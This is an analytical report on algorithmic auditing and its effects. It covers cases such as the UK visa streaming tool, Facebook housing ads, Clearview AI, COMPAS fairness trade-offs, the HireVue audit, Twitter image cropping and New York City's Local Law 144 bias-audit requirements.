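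*An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) describes an official inspector's warning in 2017 that the ratings might in practice start to decide applications. The inspector also found that the Home Office's checks ignored confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. The Home Office kept the tool for three more years. In 2020 Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, asked a court to declare it unlawful. On 3 August, before the court could hear the case, government lawyers wrote to them that the Home Office would stop using the tool, but denied that it was discriminatory.

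The inspector and the campaigners had raised similar concerns, so the threat of a court ruling was probably the main reason the Home Office suspended the tool, though other factors may have contributed. The Home Office told the press that it had already been reviewing the tool, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). Pandemic travel restrictions had also greatly reduced the number of applications, which made it a convenient time to suspend a system for sorting them.

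Because the Home Office withdrew the tool, no court tested Foxglove's claim that red ratings biased caseworkers. The difference in approval rates does not prove it, since a tool that accurately identified weak applications would also produce a large difference. An auditor could have tested the claim by giving caseworkers identical applications with different ratings.

The Home Office also used nationality again after the withdrawal. In the first replacement, staff checked four facts about each applicant, such as recent employment and the cost of the trip relative to income. In October 2021 the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities for closer scrutiny, and the next month it partly automated the process. Neal judged that this system appeared to comply with equality law but that the Home Office had to do more to ensure it stayed compliant. The Home Office (2023) replied that it had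 already implemented four of the five recommendations.

A minister told Parliament in October 2024 that neither the old system nor its replacement used AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024). If a law required audits only of "AI", the Home Office could cite this statement to argue that both were exempt.

### A settlement over Facebook's housing advertisements

In 2016 reporters from ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on Facebook that excluded users the company had associated with Black, Asian American or Hispanic people. US law prohibits racial discrimination in housing advertisements. Facebook promised to improve its checks, but when ProPublica tried again in 2017, the company approved dozens of rental advertisements that excluded protected groups.

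Fair-housing organisations sued Facebook in 2018. In a 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. It also changed a tool that found new users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, did not consider characteristics such as age and gender.

Academics then tested whether these changes were sufficient. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues gave both versions of the tool the same lists of people and compared the audiences they produced. The new version did little to reduce demographic bias, because other information about users could stand in for the characteristics Facebook had removed. Other researchers found that Facebook's delivery algorithm could show housing advertisements to racially different audiences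 even when the advertiser had targeted the same audience with each.

The US Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, and settled on the same day in June 2022. Meta agreed to end Special Ad Audiences and to build a system that would make the mix of people who saw a housing advertisement closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The parties later set numerical targets. By the end of 2023, for example, the two groups could differ by no more than 10% in estimated race or ethnicity for 81% of the advertisements covered. Meta's obligation to change its system was placed under court supervision until June 2026. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the housing law, but this was a trivial sum for the company and mattered far less than the obligation to change its system.

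Birhane and colleagues list this settlement among the effects of journalism. ProPublica started the process, but it tested the options that Facebook offered advertisers, and the company had mostly dealt with those by 2019. The 2022 settlement addressed Facebook's own algorithms, and academics had supplied much of the public evidence about them. Housing groups and federal officials provided the legal pressure, so the result can't be credited to any single audit.

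### A regulator's fine against Clearview AI

The US company Clearview AI collected photographs of people from websites and social media and let customers search them by face. In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, fined the company £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. Birhane and colleagues report a fine of £17 million, but that was the provisional amount the ICO had announced the year before.

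Clearview appealed, arguing among other things that the ICO had no jurisdiction. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled for the company, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains. The tribunal accepted that UK law could apply to a foreign company that processed data in this way, but decided that the kinds of processing the law covered did not include the activities of Clearview, whose customers were foreign police forces and government agencies.

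A higher tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. It held that Clearview's work related to monitoring UK residents' behaviour and that serving foreign governments did not exempt the company, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It sent the case back to the first tribunal to consider the fine itself, but in December it gave Clearview permission to appeal.

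The Court of Appeal scheduled the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International joined the case to argue that working for foreign police does not put a company beyond UK data-protection law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

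More than four years after the fine, the tribunals had ruled on the ICO's authority to impose it but not on whether Clearview had broken the law. Counting fines can therefore exaggerate what regulators have achieved. A more useful record would include whether the company paid and whether it deleted the data.

### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, the risk scores that Northpointe sold to US courts, had a much clearer effect on research than on the courts. The reporters compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

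| Result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, citing comparisons like the one in the last row. A judge who saw a medium or high score could draw roughly the same conclusion whatever the defendant's race.

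Both sides had described the scores correctly, and mathematicians and computer scientists soon explained how this was possible. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 30 of 100 in group B. A tool identifies 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In group A it flags 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend and 20 do not. Those 20 are 40% of the 50 who do not reoffend. In group B it flags 30 people, of whom 18 reoffend and 12 do not. Those 12 are 17% of the 70 who do not reoffend. The tool meets Northpointe's standard, but it flags people who do not reoffend more than twice as often in group A as in group B.

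Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who later worked on the child-welfare workshops, expressed the general rule as an equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders it misses. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool's flags are never wrong.

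In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores with many levels. They considered three requirements: a given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, the average score of reoffenders should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. A tool can satisfy all three only if its predictions are perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

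These proofs do not determine which standard a court should use. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge deciding how to respond to a score needs to know how often people with that score reoffend. A court could equalise false positive rates by setting different thresholds for different racial groups, but the same score would then have different consequences depending on race. The proofs also use measured reoffending rates, which depend partly on whom the police arrest.

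The dispute helped make fairness a major topic in computer science and turn ProPublica's data into a standard benchmark. The same conflict between standards arose years later over Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

Courts continued to use COMPAS after the audit. Two months after ProPublica published its findings, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the case of Eric Loomis, who objected to a judge's use of the scores in sentencing. The court discussed ProPublica's analysis but allowed judges to keep considering the scores, as long as a score did not determine the sentence. It also required a written warning stating, among other things, that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2017. Northpointe renamed itself equivant that year and continued to sell the tool.

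A judge who is warned that a score may be too high for Black defendants does not know by how much, or whether this is true of the person in court, and so does not know how to correct for it. Northpointe could also defend its product by pointing to a recognised standard that it met, a defence that the makers of the face-analysis products in Gender Shades did not have.

### How organisations abandon algorithms

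Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that organisations had abandoned or that critics wanted them to abandon. They found cases through three AI incident databases, earlier research, web searches, and consultations with activists and academics. They selected cases with enough public documentation from a range of fields, and stopped when new cases no longer revealed new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 in at least one place.

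The researchers built a timeline for each case from news reports, court documents, social media posts and other sources, and sorted the events into six phases. These can overlap, repeat or be missing:

- *Discovery.* The public learns that an algorithm exists or that it may cause harm. Pittsburgh began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017, but residents learned of it only from a research paper in October 2018.
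- *Diagnosis.* Critics gather evidence by testing the algorithm or examining how its owners designed and adopted it. In Pittsburgh, students requested public records, which showed that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities affected.
- *Dissemination.* Critics publicise their concerns. The students held online teach-ins and collected 3,600 signatures during the protests of 2020.
- *Dialogue.* The algorithm's owners respond to their critics, sometimes by trying to discredit them.
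- *Decision.* The owners repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it unchanged, or a court or legislature decides for them. Pittsburgh's city council banned predictive policing in September 2020.
- *Death.* The organisation stops using the algorithm and deals with its effects, or fails to. Most owners did not reconsider the decisions that they had already made with it.

Audits of an algorithm's outputs belong to the diagnosis phase. Johnson and colleagues call large, targeted audits highly effective and say that Gender Shades influenced the limits companies and cities placed on face recognition. But their cases show that an audit is neither necessary nor sufficient. The US National Eating Disorders Association shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after an activist posted screenshots of harmful diet advice. The screenshots were persuasive without any statistical test, and the association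 had little reason to defend a free-standing chatbot that could endanger the people it served. In Jordan, Human Rights Watch spent more than a year investigating an algorithm that allocates cash to poor families. The government had changed how it used the algorithm after complaints, but was still using it when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

In the cases studied, owners abandoned consumer products more quickly than tools that organisations used to make decisions about other people. How an organisation uses an algorithm helps to explain this difference. People can test a chatbot they use, but they may not know that a government has scored them. A welfare office also needs a way to allocate money, so it must find a replacement before it can switch an algorithm off. Court cases were especially slow and expensive. The Idaho plaintiffs' legal team spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours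 of lawyers' time to reach a settlement.

Early disclosure can let auditors act before an algorithm does harm. Missouri published its plan for an algorithm that would decide who was eligible for home care. Legal-aid organisations and researchers worked with nurses to assess 1,200 patients, and outside researchers found that the algorithm would severely cut services for a large group of residents. In Idaho, by contrast, participants learned of the new budgets from letters announcing that they had lost money.

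The study describes how abandonment happens better than it measures what causes it. The researchers write that highly visible cases were "significantly more likely" to get a timely response, but they report no statistical test. They also chose cases that had attracted criticism and left a detailed record, so the 24 abandoned algorithms can't be used to estimate how often audits in general succeed. To find out whether audits help, researchers would need to compare similar campaigns with and without an audit.

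"Abandoned" can also be an overstatement. The researchers count PredPol, a predictive policing product, as abandoned because some police departments dropped it, although dozens of US cities had contracts for it and the company later changed its name. They also discuss Idaho's budget tool as an example of abandonment through the courts, but the settlement let the department keep using it until a replacement was ready.

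### Sharing the credit for a reversal

Published accounts can credit different people with the same change. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams, British exam boards used an algorithm to assign grades. They withdrew the results within about a week and used teachers' assessments instead. Birhane and colleagues list the reversal among Foxglove's achievements, citing Foxglove's own announcement, while Johnson and colleagues emphasise student protests. Foxglove's legal threat may have mattered, but thousands of angry students and their parents would have put great pressure on the government anyway.

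Few organisations explain why they abandoned an algorithm, so it is usually hard to tell whether an audit caused the decision. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders' concerns or financial forecasts also influenced some decisions without appearing in public documents. An auditor has a stronger claim to have caused a change when the organisation responds quickly and changes exactly what the audit criticised, having defended it until then.

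A 2025 audit of the grocery-delivery company Instacart comes close to meeting these conditions. Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative recruited 437 volunteers in four US cities to put the same groceries from the same store into their online baskets at the same time, so none of these factors could explain a difference in price. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and some customers saw prices up to 23% higher than others. Retailers were running price experiments with software from Eversight, an AI pricing company that Instacart had bought in 2022.

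The organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025. Instacart initially defended the experiments as similar to tests that shops had long run in their stores, and denied that it used personal data to set prices. The audit could not refute that denial, since random experiments would also give customers different prices. On 22 December Instacart ended all such price tests on its platform, though retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. Reuters had reported five days earlier that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, was investigating the pricing tool, so fear of the regulator may have contributed. But the audit very likely prompted the reversal, given the timing and the fact that Instacart ended exactly what the audit had criticised.

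## Choosing the goal, target and audience of an audit

The organisations that audited Instacart named one company and criticised one practice, so anyone could tell whether the company had stopped it. Birhane and colleagues argue that an audit's goal, target, design, communication and scope can matter much more than its timing or the type of auditor. They advise auditors to name a target, say how they want it to respond, work with the people the system affects, and plan how to communicate their results as well as how to obtain them.

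This claim seems to conflict with their own finding that journalists and campaigners had the clearest effects. Both can be true if journalists and campaigners more often make the choices that lead to change. Suppose half of audits with a specific demand lead to a change, whoever conducts them, and a tenth of other audits do. If journalists make a specific demand in 80 of 100 audits and academics in 10 of 100, the journalists will achieve 42 changes and the academics 14.

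Birhane and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require comparing journalists and academics who had made the same choices. The type of auditor probably also matters in itself. A regulator can fine a company and a newspaper already has readers, whereas a consultant may need the client's permission to publish. The effect of timing is less obvious, because in-house auditors who act early may still fail to persuade managers, and a company can ignore external auditors who report after a product's release.

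### Goals and demands

An academic who wants an audit to change a product has to find out who could change it and what evidence would persuade them, which isn't necessary if the only aim is to publish a paper. This may help explain why Birhane and colleagues often found no clear effects from academic audits, but it doesn't prove that different goals would have produced more change.

Some audits have succeeded without an agreed goal. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) examines four cases in which ordinary users discussed possible bias in algorithms on Twitter. In one, Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague in September 2020 and noticed that Twitter's automatic preview always seemed to show Madland. Other users ran their own tests, often placing a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned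 face so far apart in one image that the preview could show only one. Nobody coordinated them, but Twitter apologised and stopped using the cropping algorithm in May 2021.

A specific demand gives an organisation something to accept or refuse, and lets others check whether it has complied. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, suggest that auditors could call for a recall, a product update, or changes to marketing or terms of service. Birhane and colleagues cite the American Civil Liberties Union and the UK's data-protection regulator as auditors that make specific demands. The organisation can still refuse. Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to end its welfare-fraud project, but the city continued it for another 20 months.

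### Named targets and public attention

When auditors criticise face-analysis software in general, each company can assume the problem lies with its competitors. Gender Shades named three companies, and all three released improved versions within months. Birhane and colleagues report that academic audits tend to produce the most observable changes when they publicly name their targets and attract attention from news outlets, activists and regulators.

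Naming a target can achieve little without that attention. In 2020 users began to complain on Twitter that Portrait AI, an app that turned photographs into 18th-century-style paintings, made people of colour look white. The developers later added a note to the app's description, apologising for training mostly on portraits of Europeans and promising to fix the problem "soon". Li and colleagues found that the problem remained when they wrote, and that the complaints had led to few news articles.

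In the other three cases, by contrast, activity surged after celebrities or other people with many followers joined in. Li and colleagues conclude that messages spreading the findings or expressing anger were especially important for getting a response. But they chose four prominent cases, so they can't show how often publicity works. Portrait AI also seems to have had only one developer, who may have lacked the resources to retrain it.

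### What affected people can establish

People who use a system encounter it in situations an auditor may not think to test. Practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that working with affected people helped them anticipate more kinds of harm. They also wanted fair pay for participants and warned against involving people only for appearances.

People can notice a problem from personal experience without knowing its cause. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, described similar experiences. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation two days after Hansson's first tweet. About a year and a half later, it concluded that there had been no illegal discrimination against women and blamed poor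 management of the card's launch.

Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms, argued that the regulator's methods fell far short of those of modern auditors. The tweets couldn't settle the dispute, because couples with equal limits had little reason to post. But the tweets were enough to start an official investigation, which many formal audits never achieve.

### Reports for different readers

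Someone who can act on an audit needs to understand what it found and what to do next. In the housing-grant example, the vendor's engineers would need the 500 pairs of applications and their scores to reproduce the problem. They could start with the 90 or more pairs in which only the English version reached the top tier. The city council would need the impact ratio of 0.70, the office's promise of equal priority, and the association's demand that staff rescore the Spanish applications. An applicant would need instructions in Spanish on how to ask for a review.

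Some findings also need more explanation than others. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), the auditor Inioluwa Deborah Raji points out that people can understand bias in face recognition by looking at photographs and error rates, but may find bias in an interest-rate algorithm harder to relate to.

The public may not understand an audit even if its report is clear, because most people may read only what the audited company chooses to quote. This happened when the candidate-screening company HireVue published an audit in January 2021.

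### HireVue and the audit it commissioned

HireVue's algorithms score job applicants' recorded answers to interview questions and, sometimes, their results in games. Some models also used visual information, such as facial movements. On 6 November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. It alleged that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition and that its secret algorithm did not meet basic standards for AI decisions, such as the OECD's principles (EPIC, 2019).

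In April and May 2020, ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, carried out an audit commissioned by HireVue. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments, which is to evaluate applicants at the start of their careers. The software scored applicants on eight qualities, including communication and adaptability, and ranked them. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were eliminated, and a person reviewed the rest.

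The auditors interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They mapped the interviewees' concerns, discussed with HireVue which were most serious, and recorded how the company planned to address them. They reviewed documents about how HireVue built and tested its models, but did not analyse the code or training data.

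The audit did uncover a problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little content. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", so the software set aside more of their videos. HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap. But equal rates of human review don't show that the algorithm scores short answers fairly.

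ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also warned that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use case might not be representative of HireVue's business. The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales.

In its press release of 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion but changed "The assessments" to "[HireVue] assessments", which made it sound as if ORCAA had approved all of them. The release said that the audit concerned early-career hiring, but called this a "representative use case". According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, people had to sign a legal agreement to read the report's warnings. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit, in an article that Low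 (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler could not quote the report because the agreement prohibited sharing it. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied mischaracterising the results.

Accounts differ on who limited the audit. Birhane and colleagues write that HireVue defined the scope. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company was open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case. According to Engler, ORCAA had proposed more holistic examinations. In its report, ORCAA says only that it encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case. Whoever suggested the limits, HireVue was the client and could have refused a wider audit. HireVue also controlled the publicity by writing the announcement and setting the terms for reading the report. O'Neil told The Markup that she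 could not comment.

HireVue stopped using visual analysis in new models early in 2020, before ORCAA began its audit, and was removing it from older models as they came up for annual review. The audit therefore did not cause the end of facial analysis, although HireVue announced it on the same day as the audit results. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, attributes the decision to research showing that visual analysis added little once the software had analysed what applicants said. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reports that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

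Public criticism also mattered. Parker told VentureBeat that the decision followed negative news coverage and an internal assessment that the benefit did not justify the concern. The campaigners' complaint attacked this feature a few months before the change, so it probably had some influence. But a fairness expert had resigned from HireVue's advisory board in 2019 over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis, and no one outside the company can say which pressure mattered most. The change was also limited, and EPIC (2021) objected that HireVue would continue to analyse applicants' speech and intonation.

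### Checking what happened next

ORCAA's report lists 20 steps to address people's concerns. HireVue had completed or begun six of them before the audit and completed four others afterwards. The remaining ten were in progress or planned. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about these steps without checking them independently, so readers could not tell how much had changed because of the audit.

A company that expects auditors to return has more reason to keep its promises. The second test of the Gender Shades products also showed the public how much each one had improved. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which more than 65% of audit practitioners said they needed, but did not have, a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time.

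Even persistent follow-up can fail if the organisation has no workable replacement. In Idaho, lawyers and a federal judge pressed the health department for more than a decade, and it still had no fair tool for setting disability budgets.

### One algorithm, two scopes

Birhane and colleagues note that critics found ORCAA's audit too high-level to support specific allegations or demands, whereas Engler called it too narrow. Both criticisms have some merit, because the audit covered only one use of HireVue's products but many possible harms, and it measured few of them in depth. HireVue later arranged for audits, starting in January 2023, that would cover several job levels and uses of its algorithms but only bias by race and gender.

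Twitter's cropping algorithm went through both a narrow audit and a broad one. The users' tests prompted Kyra Yee and colleagues to measure how the algorithm treated different racial and gender groups. Twitter then released the code and held a public "bias bounty" competition in 2021, which rewarded people for finding a wider range of harms. Twitter's researchers acknowledged afterwards that a professional audit cannot foresee every problem.

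Testing one characteristic gives a more precise answer than testing many. Suppose an auditor can test 4,000 pictures, each showing two faces, and the algorithm chooses the lighter-skinned face 54% of the time. If all 4,000 pictures test skin tone, the 95% interval runs from about 52.5% to 55.5%, which is good evidence of a preference. If the auditor divides the pictures equally among 20 characteristics, only 200 test skin tone. The interval then runs from about 47% to 61%, so the preference could be due to chance. With 20 tests, the auditor should also expect about one false alarm even if none of the characteristics matters.

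But the narrow test would miss a strong preference for younger faces, which the broad one might reveal. An auditor can do both, searching widely first and then testing the most serious suspicions on a large new sample.

Twitter had already abandoned the algorithm when it held the competition, so the broad audit cannot have caused that decision. The narrow complaint about race led to a more general solution. Twitter could have tried to make the algorithm treat groups equally, but automatic cropping would still have taken away users' freedom to decide how their pictures appeared, a problem Twitter had also acknowledged.

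### Tools for measuring, and few for pressing

Ojewale and colleagues examined the help available to auditors at each stage of their work. They collected 390 tools, defined broadly to include software, services, checklists and guides. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies.

| Stage | Number of tools | Example |
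|---|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Fairlearn, software for measuring fairness |
| Discovering harms | 43 | The AI Incident Database |
| Collecting data | 42 | Selenium, software for automating a web browser |
| Advocacy | 13 | A hub for people fighting cuts to benefits by algorithm |
| Access through the system's operator | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
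| Communicating results | 2 | Google's FACETS |

These counts add up to more than 390, so some tools must belong to more than one stage. The researchers found about six times as many tools for setting standards, gathering data and analysing performance as for discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy. Both communication tools help people visualise datasets. None of the 390 was a registry where auditors could publish their reports.

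Even the well-supported stages had gaps. The tools for setting standards included 75 statements of principles or similar documents, but only six methods for setting them with affected people. Some practitioners found the general frameworks too vague to guide an audit, and others wanted help assessing privacy and transparency as well as fairness. Journalists and other external auditors often had to write their own data collection programs and repair them whenever a website changed.

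The shortage of advocacy tools may make advocacy look more neglected than it is, because a campaigner can achieve a lot with a lawyer, a press contact and a public meeting, none of which would appear in a catalogue of tools, whereas measuring thousands of outputs almost requires software. The catalogue also consists mostly of publicly listed, English-language tools from Western organisations. The interviews provide more direct evidence, since practitioners said they struggled to follow through on their findings and had few resources for it. However, the researchers recruited many of them through their own professional networks. All five researchers also worked on the survey by Birhane and colleagues, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

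### Which disparities do people want reviewed?

Many available tools measure differences between groups, but the largest difference is not necessarily the one people most want investigated. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, using language models that acted as people of different races, gender identities or political views.

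The researchers used a US survey of how people spend their time to write scenarios with everyday choices, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. For each social group, the model GPT-5.4 played 20 people with different backgrounds and personalities, each of whom chose one of two actions. The researchers defined the disparity as the highest group's rate of choosing an action minus the lowest group's. If all 20 liberal characters and 5 of the 20 very conservative ones completed a census form online, the disparity would be 75 percentage points.

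The researchers kept 506 cases with statistically significant disparities. This figure doesn't show how common such bias is, because they searched for it and rewrote scenarios that had not produced a disparity. They then showed 500 American adults pairs of cases from a balanced set of 306. In 8,010 comparisons, participants chose which case deserved priority in a review of AI bias.

Participants gave higher priority to larger disparities only in cases about political views, where the correlation was modest (0.26). For race and gender identity, it was close to zero (0.04 and 0.06). Participants gave more weight to decisions with serious consequences and to cases in which every character in a group made the same choice. The area of life involved, such as work or health, explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority.

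The weak link with size may partly reflect how the researchers selected the cases. Every case had passed a significance test with only 20 characters per group, so participants never saw small disparities. They might have ranked a gap of 2 points well below one of 50. When two participants judged the same pair of cases, they chose the same one only 52.9% of the time, barely more often than chance, although all participants' combined choices did distinguish some high-priority cases from low-priority ones.

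The written explanations show a more serious problem with relying on public opinion. Participants often asked whether a disparity seemed realistic, and some judged this by their own stereotypes. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female characters did, one participant objected that the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children. Others accepted disparities that matched what they already believed about a group.

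Participants gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority overall. In one case, ranked 276th of 306, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. Some participants found the choice believable, even though the model had made 20 different people behave identically. The participants were not a representative sample of the public or of the groups in the scenarios, so non-binary people might have ranked the case differently. Alexander and colleagues recommend including people from the groups concerned and recording disagreements alongside the rankings. An auditor who investigated only the highest-ranked cases could miss stereotypes that most participants took for granted.

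## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves auditors much less to decide. The law defines the target as software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, and city officials have prescribed the calculations. Employers must post the results on their websites, where job applicants can read them. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) call Local Law 144 the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

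### Tools, employers and auditors

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion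 based on other factors.

Two employers can therefore score résumés with the same program and have different obligations. Suppose the first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a written test 30% each. It needs an audit. If the second gives each of the three a third of the weight, it needs one only if it lets the score overrule the other two.

The law applies to jobs at an office in the city, even part-time, and to remote jobs associated with such an office. It covers every stage of screening, not just the final decision. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it does not cover software that searches a résumé database or invites people to apply, because the people found or invited have not yet applied for a specific job.

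The employer or the tool's vendor hires the auditor, so these are commissioned audits. The auditor must not work for either company, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The department does not keep a list of approved auditors.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

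This tool just meets the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8. If it had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78. The rule is only a guideline, and a tool with a ratio above 0.8 can still discriminate.

Other tools only give each applicant a score. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants, and compares the rates in the same way. This method can miss a disparity at the cut-off an employer uses. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 are men and 4 are women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.25.

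The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. In the department's worked example of a résumé-screening tool, this produces 23 ratios. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. Leaving out the ratio avoids misleading results but makes disparities affecting the smallest groups harder to see.

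The auditor should use records of real applicants. These may come from several employers and different kinds of job. In the Stanford study of pymetrics, however, pooling positions hid adverse impact in individual positions. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" instead. The department has set no requirements for how auditors create this data.

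### Publication, penalties and no pass mark

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date it began using the tool, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. Applicants who live in the city must receive at least ten business days' notice that the employer will use a tool. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to grant the request.

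An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to give notice.

The law sets no pass mark. In the department's second worked example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The employer might still be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination, but the department doesn't enforce those and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

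The law attaches no consequence to a poor audit result, so any effect depends on what people do with the information. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes how this design was expected to work. Well-informed applicants and concern for reputation would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools, and a market for auditors would spread good practice. This can happen only if employers publish their audits and applicants find them.

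### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as a job applicant might. Most of the employers in their sample had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
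|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use hiring tools, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tools, or might never have heard of the law. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have kept its audit results private, or have posted the report where the students didn't look. Notices were even harder to count, because employers can email them to applicants and the students didn't apply for jobs.

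Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law, because they can't see how much weight the employer gives to a score. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if the law applied to only 20 of the 391 employers, but 9% if it applied to 200.

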